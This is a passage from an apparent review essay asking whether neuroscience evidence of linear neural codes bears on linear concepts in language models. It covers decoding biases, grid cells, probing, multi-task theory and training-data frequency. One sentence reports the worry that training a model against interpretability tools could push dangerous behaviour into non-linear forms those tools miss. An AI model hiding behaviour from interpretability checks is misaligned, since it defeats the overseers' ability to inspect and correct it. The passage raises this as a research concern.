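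Recordings also show curvature. *Nonlinear manifolds underlie neural population activity during behaviour* (Fortunato et al., 2022), a conference abstract, reports that a curved manifold captured activity in monkeys' motor cortex during reaching better than a flat one. The team later found curved manifolds in the motor cortex of mice and humans and in the mouse striatum, a deeper brain area. Curvature varied between regions and was easier to see in more complex tasks.

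De and Chaudhuri give two possible reasons why PCA has nonetheless worked well in many studies. Simple tasks may limit how many dimensions the activity can occupy, and some regions may really have flatter codes, perhaps including those whose codes generalize across contexts.

However, a code that scores high on their measure can be easier for a linear decoder to read than one that scores low. When each neuron responds to a narrow range of head directions, a decoder can pick out any range by adding up the neurons that prefer it. With very broad tuning, the loop is close to a flat circle, and a point on it is roughly (cos θ, sin θ). A weighted sum can separate north from south on this circle, but it can't separate north and south from east and west, because both pairs average to (0, 0). The less curved code is harder to decode here because it spans fewer dimensions, just as a few neurons allow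 fewer divisions of a set of conditions than many do.

### Which of these count against linear concepts?

These cases involve three different kinds of non-linearity.

| Kind | Examples | What one weighted sum can do |
|---|---|---|
| Curved manifold | Head direction with narrow tuning, place cells | Pick out any part of the manifold |
| Tangled variable | Position in grid cells, width of the tilt curve in V1 | Recover the variable partly or not at all |
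| Variable readable only within a context | Position on half the track, orientation at a fixed phase | Recover it in one context, then fail in others |

A curved manifold is evidence against a single direction for the variable. For example, turning the head ten degrees to the left moves the activity one way when the animal faces north and the opposite way when it faces south. But a ring, such as the one some language models use for the days of the week, can still count as linear under Olah's 2024 definition if other variables shift the whole ring without bending it. Gardner and colleagues found that cells kept their places on the torus across environments and sleep, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether the torus adds to the codes for other things. Curved manifolds in the brain are therefore a reason to expect some concepts in language models to have more than one dimension,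 but they are little evidence on whether concepts combine by addition.

Tangled variables count more strongly against the idea that every variable an animal uses has a direction in each brain area that carries it. They also weaken the readout argument, because grid cells encode position in a form that no single downstream neuron can read as a number, and the next area converts it. A defender could reply that the grid-cell phases are the real concepts and are linear, but this reply has the same weakness as choosing the concepts after looking inside the network.

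It is less clear which concepts in a language model the grid code resembles. Location has a very large number of possible values, and an animal has to keep adding each movement to its estimate of location, so repeating phases save many neurons. Numbers and dates are probably the nearest equivalents. Sentiment has neither property, so a rat's grid cells are weak evidence about how a model would store it.

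Variables that a weighted sum can read only within a given context are the most direct evidence against linear concepts, because the direction that works in one context fails in another. They are also the easiest to mistake for linear ones. Yang, Walker and colleagues point out that if the same face is always shown in the same pose, linear operations could detect small changes in its expression, but they stop working once the pose varies. Testing a decoder in a new context helps to catch this mistake, but the test has to cover enough cases. In the grid example, the sum fitted to positions 0 to 5 is still exactly right at positions 7, 8 and 11, so a test at only those positions would miss the problem.

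## How far does the record reflect what neuroscientists were able to decode?

Most linear codes that neuroscientists report come from the same kind of experiment. The researcher chooses a few variables, trains an animal on a task that varies them, records from cells that respond, fits a weighted sum to the recordings and publishes the variables that the fit recovers. Each stage makes a linear code more likely to be reported than a non-linear one, though the evidence for this is stronger for some stages than others.

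### The researcher chooses the variables

An experiment can only reveal the variables that its stimuli vary. Bae, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, demonstrated this by studying an artificial network as if it were a brain. They trained it to sort small photographs into ten classes, then examined the output unit for trucks. Whether an image showed a truck explained 61% of the variance in that unit's activity. When they left out the truck pictures, the unit seemed to prefer cars, which explained 30% of the variance, so a researcher without truck pictures would have reported it as a unit for cars.

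They also added one logo to the cat pictures and another to the dog pictures. Accuracy on cats and dogs rose from 38% to 78%, and a reconstruction of what drove the cat and dog units showed mainly the logos. Anyone who had missed the logos would have concluded that the network represented cats well.

Experimenters can't avoid this problem by showing every possible image. Olshausen pointed out in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on a 2004 chapter with David Field, that a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2<sup>384</sup> possible versions, which is more than 10<sup>100</sup>. Physiologists therefore used bars, spots and stripes, and described V1 cells by their responses to them. Bae and colleagues cite a later experiment in which awake macaques viewed a much wider set of patterns. Many neurons in the upper layers of V1 were highly selective for curves, corners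 and junctions. Most of these neurons also had a preferred orientation, so the older description was accurate but incomplete.

Researchers tend to study variables the animal has to act on, such as reward or object category, which could bias the record towards linear codes. If the brain gives shared directions mainly to variables like these, experiments will make such directions look more common than they are.

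### Simple tasks produce simple activity

Across many experiments, from insects' sense of smell to monkeys' arm movements, a few dimensions capture most of the variance in the average activity of hundreds of neurons. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, argue that the task is often the cause. They define neuronal task complexity as roughly the number of distinct activity patterns that could appear during an experiment.

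Suppose a monkey reaches in any direction, each reach lasts 600 milliseconds, and neural activity changes substantially with every 90 degrees of direction and every 150 milliseconds. That allows about four distinct patterns across directions and four over time, for a task complexity of about 16. Gao and Ganguli prove that the data can't have more dimensions than the task complexity, however many neurons researchers record. They found that task complexity accounted for the low dimensionality of recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys that reached in eight directions.

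The theory also implies that the number of neurons needed to recover the shape of the activity grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity, so recording a few hundred can be enough to describe it accurately. But the description covers only the brain's activity during that task, and Gao and Ganguli conclude that richer data require harder tasks.

*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) cites evidence that stimulus-driven activity has about as many dimensions as there are task conditions, and reports that activity between stimuli has more dimensions. *Characterizing the nonlinear structure of shared variability in cortical neuron populations* (2019) found that it took many more dimensions to describe activity in a prefrontal population than in V1 populations. The prefrontal animals were awake and making decisions, unlike the V1 animals, but the paper notes that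 movements and other uncontrolled behaviour could also explain the difference.

Simple tasks help linear decoders in two ways. When there are few conditions, a weighted sum of neural activity can separate them into nearly any two groups. And when a variable covers only a narrow range, a curved code looks almost straight. If activity moves around a circle as an animal's head turns, the arc for a 30-degree turn departs from a straight line by at most about 7% of the distance covered. A linear decoder would track the head's angle well over that range, but no single direction in the activity could track it over a full turn.

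### Which cells end up in the data

Olshausen's "generous estimate" was that physiologists had by then adequately sampled 40% of the neurons in V1. They had missed 5–10% because their spikes were small, another 5–10% because they didn't respond to the stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fired, with some overlap between these groups.

The Allen Institute (2019) compares the early experiments to fishing expeditions, because researchers moved one electrode through the brain until they found a neuron that responded reliably to some image. Its survey covered nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual areas of mice. Fewer than 10% behaved like the textbook model. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably but in more specialized ways than the model predicts, and the others did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment. The textbook model came from cats and monkeys, which have sharper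 central vision than mice, so the share of neurons that fit it may be different in those animals.

Keeping only cells that respond to the variable of interest is more likely to make a code look linear than leaving out quiet cells, which doesn't have that effect by itself. Suppose that 10 of 100 neurons have activity +1 for squares and −1 for circles, whatever the colour, and the other 90 have +1 for a red square or a blue circle and −1 for a blue square or a red circle. Across all 100 neurons, the parallelism score for shape is −0.8, so the shape direction nearly reverses between colours. Each of the 90 neurons has the same average response to squares as to circles, so a researcher who keeps only neurons whose average response differs between the shapes is left with the other 10, and the score becomes 1.

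Choosing cells by reliability is a milder filter. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, a modelling study, used only cells whose responses to the same images agreed between two halves of the trials, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.3. This removes noisy cells, but it can also remove cells whose responses depend on something that changed between trials, such as what the animal was doing. Majaj and colleagues chose sites by how strongly the sites responded to images, which is a safer criterion than whether they distinguished the categories under test.

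### Why the decoder is usually a weighted sum

*Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) reports that the vast majority of studies in cognitive neuroscience use linear models to relate brain activity to other variables. A major reason is that linear models need little data and modest computing power. A linear decoder for 200 neurons has 200 weights to fit. A decoder that also uses the square of each neuron's activity and the product of every pair has 20,300, far too many to fit in an experiment with a few hundred trials.

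It is unclear what researchers would find with enough data. Ivanova and colleagues say that few studies have checked how the choice of model depends on dataset size. In brain-imaging work that predicts people's traits from the correlations between brain regions, some groups found that non-linear models did markedly better, while others found that linear models did equally well even with several thousand images.

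What neuroscientists can decode also depends on the instrument. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which combines the activity of a great many neurons over several seconds. Ivanova and colleagues cite a study in which linear models best described how regions' fMRI activity was related at rest, along with evidence against that result. The study's explanation was that averaging over neurons and time might hide the non-linearity.

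Neuroscientists also defend linear decoders as stand-ins for the next brain area, which is the readout argument again. Ivanova and colleagues reply that a decoder usually combines every recorded neuron or voxel, whereas real brain areas probably read selectively and non-linearly. When the data come from the whole brain, the decoder cannot stand in for any brain area.

### "Explicit" means linear by definition

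Ritchie and colleagues quote several neuroscientists who make linear decodability part of the meaning of "explicit" information. In 2013, for example, Kriegeskorte and Kievit called a property explicitly represented if it can be read out as a linear combination of the neurons' activities. Researchers using this definition can still discover that one brain area represents faces explicitly and another does not, but they can't discover that explicit representations are linear, because that is true by definition.

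Researchers who use this definition tend to distrust stronger decoders. Ritchie and colleagues quote a 2005 warning from Kamitani and Tong that a non-linear decoder's results may reflect the decoder's own abilities rather than the tuning of the neurons. That precaution is sensible when asking how much processing the brain has already done. But it also means that when only a non-linear decoder can recover a variable, researchers tend to conclude that the area hasn't made it explicit, rather than that the brain stores and uses it in a non-linear form.

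### What gets published

Olshausen complained that the emphasis on "telling a story" leads investigators to show where a theory fits the data, not where it fits poorly. Nobody has measured how much this affects decoding studies. *Assessing robustness against potential publication bias in Activation Likelihood Estimation (ALE) meta-analyses* describes the number of unpublished fMRI results as largely unknown. *Identification of a diagnosis-selective neurobiological substrate* cites a simulation study that put the share of experiments missing from BrainMap, a large database of brain-imaging results, at only 6%. That estimate may not apply to decoding, because BrainMap collects the locations of changes in brain activity.

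Researchers do publish failures to decode, especially when a theory depends on them. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* compared two rival theories. With electrodes inside the skull, decoders recovered which way a face was pointing when they used signals from the back of the brain, but not when they used signals from prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal data were five to nine times as likely if face direction could not be decoded there as if it could.

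An area can carry information that a decoder fails to recover, though researchers usually treat such a failure as evidence that the information is absent. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study of the macaque's face patches, small regions whose neurons respond to faces. fMRI decoders could not recover a face's identity from the patches nearest the front, although recordings from single neurons show that those patches strongly represent identity. So even if journals published every failure, we wouldn't know how often the information was present in a form the decoder couldn't read.

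### Decoders use whatever they can find

Ritchie and colleagues mainly argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that the dictum is false because linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

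The main example is V1, where researchers already know how neurons encode orientation. fMRI decoders can tell which way a striped pattern is tilted, but the groups of neurons that share a preferred orientation are too finely spaced for voxels to resolve. The decoder might be using slight imbalances in how voxels sample these groups, a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the pattern. In one study, researchers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, even though most neurons in MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion.

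In an experiment on shape recognition, decoders recovered an object's category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, a later area. The later area was the only one where the category was decodable on correct trials and not on incorrect ones. Ritchie and colleagues accept this match with behaviour as some evidence that people used the signal there, but not enough, because one area's activity can correlate with behaviour even if another area has to reformat the information before use. They prefer tests based on a psychological model. For example, if people judge an object faster the further the activity it evokes lies from the decoder's boundary, the decoder's format probably has something to do with how people decide.

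Most of their examples come from fMRI, so they cast less doubt on recordings of single neurons or small groups, such as those from IT and the hippocampus. Greediness still matters there. If a linear decoder can succeed because of how a map happens to lie across the cortex, its success doesn't show that the brain arranged the information for a linear reader.

### A decoder that outperformed its network

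Bae and colleagues also tested how much a decoder can overstate what a network represents. Their network classified about 53% of all test images correctly but only 28% of cats, where guessing would give 10%. They then fitted a linear decoder to the last hidden layer's activity to separate cats from everything else, and it was right on 82% of cat images, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher who saw only the decoder's result might conclude that the network represents cats well.

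Part of the gap comes from the number of options. By a standard model of such choices, a signal strong enough to pick the right one of two labels 82% of the time would pick the right one of ten only about 44% of the time, if all the wrong labels were equally easy to confuse with the right one. The 82% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the decoder called other animals cats. The simulation is a good warning about comparing accuracies, but it doesn't show that a decoder can make a non-linear code look linear, because the cat signal was already linear, though weak. The network's own output units compute weighted sums of that layer's activity.

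### Strong signals hide weak ones

Researchers can avoid choosing variables in advance by looking for the strongest patterns in the data, as PCA does, but this has its own bias. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss a small network that learned two yes/no tasks on the same inputs. The answer to the easy task was a linear function of the input, and the answer to the hard one was a highly non-linear function. The network got both right on every new input, but in the layer just before the output, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. PCA's main patterns showed the easy answer clearly and hardly any trace of the hard one.

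Training the network on the hard task first narrowed the gap, so it exists partly because networks usually learn easy features earlier. The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a non-linear function such as exclusive-or in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found similar biases towards features more common in the training data.

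Both answers were linearly readable in that last layer, so the experiment shows a bias towards simple variables, not simple formats. The result is still relevant to the brain, because a researcher who follows the strongest signals will mostly find variables that were easy to compute. Lampinen and colleagues call this a "streetlight effect". Intervening on the activity doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually intervene on patterns they have already found.

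### Results that selection can't easily explain

Some of the evidence withstands these objections because the experiment could have turned out differently. Using the same images for both areas, Majaj and colleagues found that linear readouts from IT matched human performance but linear readouts from V4 did not. Choosing variables, tasks and cells that suit linear readouts would have helped both areas, so it can't easily explain the difference. The comparison is strong evidence that the format changes between the two areas, but only weak evidence that "linear" is the best description of IT's format.

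Tests across contexts can also fail, as they did for most of the decodable divisions of the eight conditions in Bernardi and colleagues' recordings. But the researchers designed those conditions, so the result covers only variables that can be built from them.

Neuroscientists also publish evidence of non-linear codes, such as grid cells, which researchers discovered by plotting where single neurons fired as rats moved around. A field that relied only on linear decoders could have missed them.

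### How much selection weakens the evidence

A made-up example shows how selection can weaken the evidence. Suppose we think a brain is equally likely to be mostly linear or not, and then a study reports a linear code. If researchers would report one 90% of the time in a mostly linear brain and 20% of the time otherwise, the probability that the brain is mostly linear rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If selection raises the 20% to 60%, that probability rises only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

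| Illustrative case | Chance of the report if the brain is mostly linear | Chance of the report otherwise | Probability of a mostly linear brain after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Some selection | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Selection so strong that either brain would look linear | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A harder test, such as transfer to a new context | 50% | 15% | 77% |

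The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a result is if the brain is mostly linear than if it isn't. A mostly linear brain passes the harder test only half the time, but a pass is still much better evidence than an ordinary decoding result after selection.

Having many reports doesn't necessarily help. With chances of 90% and 60% for each study, five successes in five independent studies would raise the probability to 88%. If the five successes came from eight studies and the three failures went unpublished, the correct probability would be 11%. Readers who see only the published studies can't tell which of these happened.

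### Interpretability researchers have the same habits

Linear codes also turn up often inside artificial networks, but they may not independently confirm the brain findings, because the method for finding them came from neuroscience. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) traces the practice of training a classifier on a system's internal activity to brain-imaging studies from 2003 onwards, and says that several groups brought it to artificial networks around 2016. One of these groups, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, found in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) that linear probes separated classes increasingly well in deeper layers. This resembles the untangling in visual cortex, but Alain and Bengio explained it as an indirect consequence of requiring the last layer to separate the classes linearly.

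Language model researchers also adopted the precaution against strong decoders. Lee and colleagues mention a well-known study of grammar in language models that used a linear probe so that the probe itself could not learn to parse sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe's failure is ambiguous too, since low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe isn't expressive enough to find it.

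Language model researchers can record every unit and run millions of sentences through a model, so they avoid the missing cells and shortage of trials that limit neuroscientists. Linear methods are still standard, and many researchers now justify them by citing the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list 38 papers that use the hypothesis as a methodological assumption, 11 that offer supporting examples (two of which are also among the 38), and 6 that offer counterexamples.

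Many of these papers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activity vector by adding up a few directions from a long list. A sparse autoencoder describes activity with directions whether or not the underlying code is linear, so finding directions this way is not evidence for linearity. Lee and colleagues point out that a paper's observations remain valid even if the linearity hypothesis fails for its model and concept. But if the researchers never tried a non-linear method, they can't rule out that one would have worked better.

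Agreement between the two fields is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each field's report is 1.5 times as likely if brains and language models are both mostly linear as it is if they aren't, as in the second row of the table. Two independent reports would raise the probability that both are mostly linear from 50% to 69%. If the second field got its result only because it used the same filter as the first, the probability would stay at 60%, the same as after the first report alone.

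Beren lists this worry among six possible explanations for why networks look linear. On this account, our brains "can only really perceive linear features", so we miss the massively non-linear ones. Beren adds that training a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into non-linear forms that the tools can't detect. A commenter made a milder version of the point, that researchers know linear algebra so well that they may treat every problem as linear. Even so, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* counts the success of linear probes in artificial networks and of linear methods in neuroscience as two separate pieces of evidence.

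## Do different learning rules and training goals break the comparison?

Even without these selection effects, brains and language models would still have learned in very different ways. A language model starts with random weights and trains on trillions of tokens of text. At each token it predicts the next one, and the backpropagation algorithm traces the error back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. An animal learns by acting, and its feedback is mostly food, pain or nothing at all, rather than the right answer. Evolution also sets up much of its wiring before it learns anything. Neuroscientists still dispute how synapses change, though each synapse probably relies on nearby signals, such as the activity of the two neurons it connects and the release of dopamine after an unexpected reward.

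Differences in learning rules and training goals weaken the comparison only if linear concepts depend on them. Evidence from brains would be of little use if parallel directions came from the formula that turns a model's activity into word probabilities, since brains have no such formula. But if parallel directions came from having to do many things with the same few variables, the evidence would be relevant, because brains have to do that too.

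### Accuracy alone doesn't produce parallel directions

A system can do a task well without having parallel directions, as the code with one unit per picture shows. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) make the same point in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* about a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even and as small or large.

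*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear units, almost any hidden representation can support the same function, including one in which the items form the shape of an elephant.

Something other than accuracy therefore has to favour parallel directions. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, it is a small penalty on large weights, which engineers usually include when they train language models too. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer whose outputs are the variables themselves, such as "odd" and "small". Every solution that minimizes the error plus the penalty has perfectly parallel directions, and the result extends to several kinds of non-linear unit and to deeper networks. But the proof assumes that the groups are the same size and that the network is trained to output exactly the variables in question, whereas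 language models aren't trained to output sentiment or truthfulness at every token.

### Many tasks that depend on the same variables

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, did not require the network's outputs to be the variables themselves. A first network scrambled five hidden variables into a sparse code, with only about 4% of units active at a time. A second network received this code and learned a number of yes/no tasks. The answer to each task was set by which side of a random flat boundary the input fell on in the space of the five variables, so it usually depended on several variables at once.

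After training, Johnston and Fusi fitted a linear decoder on half of that space and tested it on the other half. The decoder did poorly when the network had been trained on one or two tasks. With eight tasks, it was right more than 90% of the time, even though the network had never been trained to sort the inputs that way.

This is because the answers to many such tasks are closely related. If ten tasks all depend on the same five variables, their answers vary in roughly five independent ways. The output layer takes weighted sums of the hidden units, so training strengthens a component of the hidden activity with about five dimensions. The five variables are a natural way to organize that activity.

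The result held under several changes that make training more like an animal's life. When each example came with the answer to only one task, the network needed 11 tasks to pass 90%. When each task applied only in some contexts, it needed 14. Johnston and Fusi also tried tasks that didn't follow the variables. They divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random, so many tasks were more complicated versions of "red square or blue circle". A network that learned only these grid tasks didn't develop strongly shared directions. One that learned 15 ordinary tasks along with 45 grid tasks did, with some non-linear distortion. Johnston and Fusi compare this mixture of shared directions and distortion with the one in the monkeys' hippocampus and prefrontal cortex.

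An animal uses the ripeness of fruit to decide what to pick, eat, store or leave. Next-word prediction also consists of many tasks, because the choice between any two words depends on some of the concepts in the text. On this account, the two goals look different but are similar in that both involve many tasks that depend on shared concepts. Johnston and Fusi also suggest that learning to predict the sensory results of one's own actions could be a form of multi-tasking.

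They predict that if an animal's tasks use only three of five variables, all five will still be present in its neural activity, but only those three will have shared directions. By the same reasoning, a language model should have shared directions for the variables that next-word prediction relies on. Whether a text is positive affects many of its later words, but whether a statement is true may matter much less, because people often write false statements in the same style as true ones.

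*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) gives some evidence that a transformer's internal geometry depends on its training tasks as well as on the world behind them. The paper trained models from scratch on seven tasks about the same map of cities. Different tasks produced different geometries, with the distance task especially far from the others, and training on several tasks together brought the geometries closer.

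### Does the learning rule matter?

Johnston and Fusi repeated their experiment with reinforcement learning, in which the network receives rewards instead of correct answers. The network failed to learn some tasks in the time allowed, but with about ten tasks the shared directions appeared again. This only partly tests the difference between brains and language models, because the feedback changed but the network still adjusted its weights by following gradients, the kind of calculation backpropagation performs.

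Brains may not differ so much from language models in their learning rule either. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* cites a series of studies showing that biologically plausible mechanisms can at least approximate gradient descent. However, this doesn't establish that neurons actually learn this way.

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) prove a result that applies to any system that is good enough at its tasks, however it learned them. The system receives noisy observations of a hidden point and has to give the probability that the point lies on one side of each of several lines. A probability near 0% or 100% means the system's estimate of the point is far from the line, and 50% means the estimate is on it, so the probabilities reveal the estimated distance from every line. If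 there are at least as many lines as dimensions and their directions differ enough, these distances determine the estimated point. A system that gets all the probabilities right must therefore contain an estimate of the point, and a linear decoder can recover that estimate if the system uses the usual S-shaped output function.

The proof needs noise because without it the probabilities would all be 0 or 1, so they would show only which side of a line the point is on, not how far it is from the line.

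Vafidis and colleagues checked the result in recurrent networks, which carry activity from one moment to the next, and in small transformers. In the recurrent networks, a linear decoder fitted on three quarters of the space explained 96% of the variance in the remaining quarter, compared with 97% when it was fitted on all four quarters.

This is the best theoretical reason to think that the learning rule doesn't matter much. The theorem guarantees that a linear decoder can recover the variables. When there are many more tasks than variables and the lines are random, it also guarantees that the decoder's weights for different variables are nearly perpendicular. But a linear decoder can also recover shape and colour with perpendicular weights from the code with one unit per picture, and that code's parallelism score is still 0. The good transfer between quarters was found in these particular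 networks, which all learned by gradient descent. A brain with a different learning rule could meet the theorem's conditions and still transfer poorly.

### What next-word prediction adds

The best-known theory of linear concepts in language models relies on a way of computing next-word probabilities that brains lack. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model of text in which a context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen". The language model gives each word a vector, scores the word by taking the dot product of that vector with the context's activity vector, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Under softmax, the logarithm of the odds of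 "king" against "queen" equals the dot product of the context's vector with the difference between the two word vectors.

Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, male words are three times as likely as their female counterparts. Then, in terms of word vectors, the dot product of king minus queen with any such context's vector must be ln 3, or about 1.1, and so must that of man minus woman. The two differences are therefore equal, and so parallel, except in directions orthogonal to all of these context vectors.

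Real text doesn't have such constant odds, and Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent, so they give a second argument based on how gradient descent behaves. After a context that fixes the gender as male, "queen" should have a probability near 0, so the score difference between "king" and "queen" has to keep growing during training. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent gradually turns the vector king minus queen towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. Man minus woman has to separate the same contexts, so it turns towards the same direction, and the cosine between the two vectors approaches 1.

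Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure comes from learning the probabilities of words, not from a particular architecture. Their simulations produced it from random concept graphs, and some of their predictions held in Meta's LLaMA-2. But Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only to the last layer. The argument from gradient descent is also limited, because it is about the word vectors and assumes the model's activity stays fixed.

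If the theory explains why language models have linear concepts, the models would have them whether or not brains do, so finding linear concepts in the hippocampus would add no evidence about the models. The brain evidence is most useful for the middle layers, which the theory doesn't cover.

### A formula for the effect of the goal

Yang and colleagues give a formula for how much the training targets matter compared with the inputs. In their simplest case, a linear network with one hidden layer takes pictures that vary in shape and colour and learns by gradient descent to produce a list of target numbers for each one.

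Any code for the four pictures splits into four parts: one that is the same for every picture, one that changes sign with shape, one that changes sign with colour, and an interaction, which has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the opposite sign for blue squares and red circles. Only the interaction can make the shape direction differ between colours. Let ν be the squared length of the interaction divided by the squared length of the shape part. If the parts are at right angles, the parallelism score for shape is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The code with one shape unit and one colour unit has no interaction, so ν is 0 and the score is 1. With one unit per picture, the shape part and the interaction are equally long, so ν is 1 and the score is 0.

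The inputs have one such ratio, ν<sub>x</sub>, and the targets have another, ν<sub>y</sub>. Yang and colleagues prove that at the end of training the hidden layer's score is

(1 − √(ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub>)) / (1 + √(ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub>)).

If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the score is 1. Otherwise both matter equally in a network with one hidden layer. Suppose ν<sub>x</sub> is 0.25, so that the inputs themselves score 0.6:

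| ν<sub>y</sub> (interaction in the targets) | Score of the targets | Final score, one hidden layer | Final score in the last of four hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The square root comes from how the parts grow. Early in training, each part of the hidden code grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. When ν<sub>x</sub> is 0.25 and ν<sub>y</sub> is 0.04, the interaction's growth rate is a hundredth of the shape part's. Later, as the error shrinks, growth slows, and the square of each part's strength increases steadily at a rate proportional to the same product. The ratio of the strengths therefore settles at √0.01, or 0.1, and the score at 0.9/1.1.

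The difference in goals could hurt the comparison here. A researcher who trains an animal or a network to report shape and colour separately has chosen targets with ν<sub>y</sub> = 0. Yang and colleagues say that ν<sub>y</sub> may not be negligible for next-word prediction, because the next word is a random draw from many possible ones. It can also be large for a simpler reason. If each of the four combinations of royalty and gender calls for its own word ("king", "queen", "man" or "woman"), and each word has its own slot in the list of targets, then ν<sub>y</sub> is 1. The formula then gives 0.33 for the inputs in the table, although the argument by Jiang and colleagues would make the word vectors perfectly parallel in the end. These results don't contradict each other, because one is about hidden activity under squared error and the other is about word vectors under softmax. But they show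 that knowing a model is trained to predict the next word isn't enough to tell us whether to expect linear concepts.

Inputs that keep properties separate can make up for training targets that don't. Text may well do this better than images, because writers often use different words for different properties.

### Depth and starting weights

With more hidden layers, the last layer's parallelism score moves closer to the targets' score. Depth therefore raises the score when the targets have less interaction than the inputs and lowers it when they have more, as the table shows. Within one network, the score moves steadily from the inputs' value to the last layer's value. This fits the rise from V4 to IT that Yang and colleagues found in macaques. It doesn't fit a peak in the middle layers, where probes and steering usually work best in language models, though those results don't measure the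 parallelism score directly.

The starting weights affect how high the score gets during training, but not its final value. If they are very small, the shape part grows large while the interaction is still tiny, so the score comes close to 1 and later falls back. The smaller the starting weights, the longer it stays there. A network that stops training during this period looks as if it had perfectly linear concepts, even if the formula predicts a lower final score. With large starting weights, the score never gets far above its final value. Starting weights could matter for brains too, because an animal is not born with tiny random connections, but it is hard to guess whether they would raise or lower the score. Evolution could have built parallel directions in from the start, or left strong connections that learning can't easily reorganize.

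Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on image networks with up to eight blocks of layers, using pictures of red or blue cubes and spheres with varied backgrounds, sizes and angles. Larger starting weights lowered the highest score the networks reached, deeper networks ended with higher scores, and later layers scored higher than earlier ones. The agreement is encouraging because these networks contain non-linear units, which the simple theory leaves out, but it covers only the direction of each effect, not its size.

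### Non-linear units weaken the directions

Language models also contain non-linear units, and the type of unit changes how much the training targets affect the final score. With S-shaped units, the score stays close to the formula's value, but with ReLU units it depends much more on the inputs and less on the targets. Clean targets guarantee a score of 1 in the simple network, but in a ReLU network they do so only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape part (ν<sub>x</sub> of at most 1). If the interaction dominates the inputs, the score approaches −1 even with clean targets.

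So in networks with ReLU-like units, including most language models, the difference in goals may matter less than the difference in inputs. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this is one reason such units work well for next-word prediction, where nobody can design clean targets but the inputs have a lot of structure.

These scores all describe the weighted sums that go into the units. The activation function then moves the score towards 0, as in V1, and the drop can be large. The paper's formulas give a score of only 0.47 for the output of a very wide ReLU layer whose input is a perfect code with shape and colour equally strong.

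Yang and colleagues looked for the effect in the small Gemma 4 model, using the 18 translation concepts described earlier. They replaced only the non-linear function in the last feed-forward block with a linear one, then measured the last layer again. The score rose for every concept, and the average went from 0.207 to 0.242. Probe accuracy on unseen word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and fell for only one concept, French to Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

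The direction of the change is consistent, but the gain in accuracy is tiny. Each probe was tested on 80 words, so the average gain is less than one extra correct word per concept, and the drop for French to Spanish is a single word. The score remains far below 1 after the change. The residual stream carries what all the earlier layers added to it, and removing one block's curve can't undo that. The experiment supports the claim that non-linear units weaken shared directions a little in a real language model, but it doesn't show that they are the main reason the directions are so far from parallel.

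### How often the model meets a fact

How much training a concept gets also matters in practice, though the theories consider only whether training requires the concept. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as a country's largest city or the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit one matrix and a constant that together approximate the model's computation from its middle-layer activity for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the final activity that yields the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the matrix to edit the subject's activity to change the answer to, for example, "guitar", and counted how often this worked.

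They compared the results with how often the subject and the answer occurred together in the training text, which they could count because the text is public. Across relations, the correlation between this frequency and the success of the edits was 0.82. The edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had occurred together often enough:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
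|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | About 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | About 4,000 |

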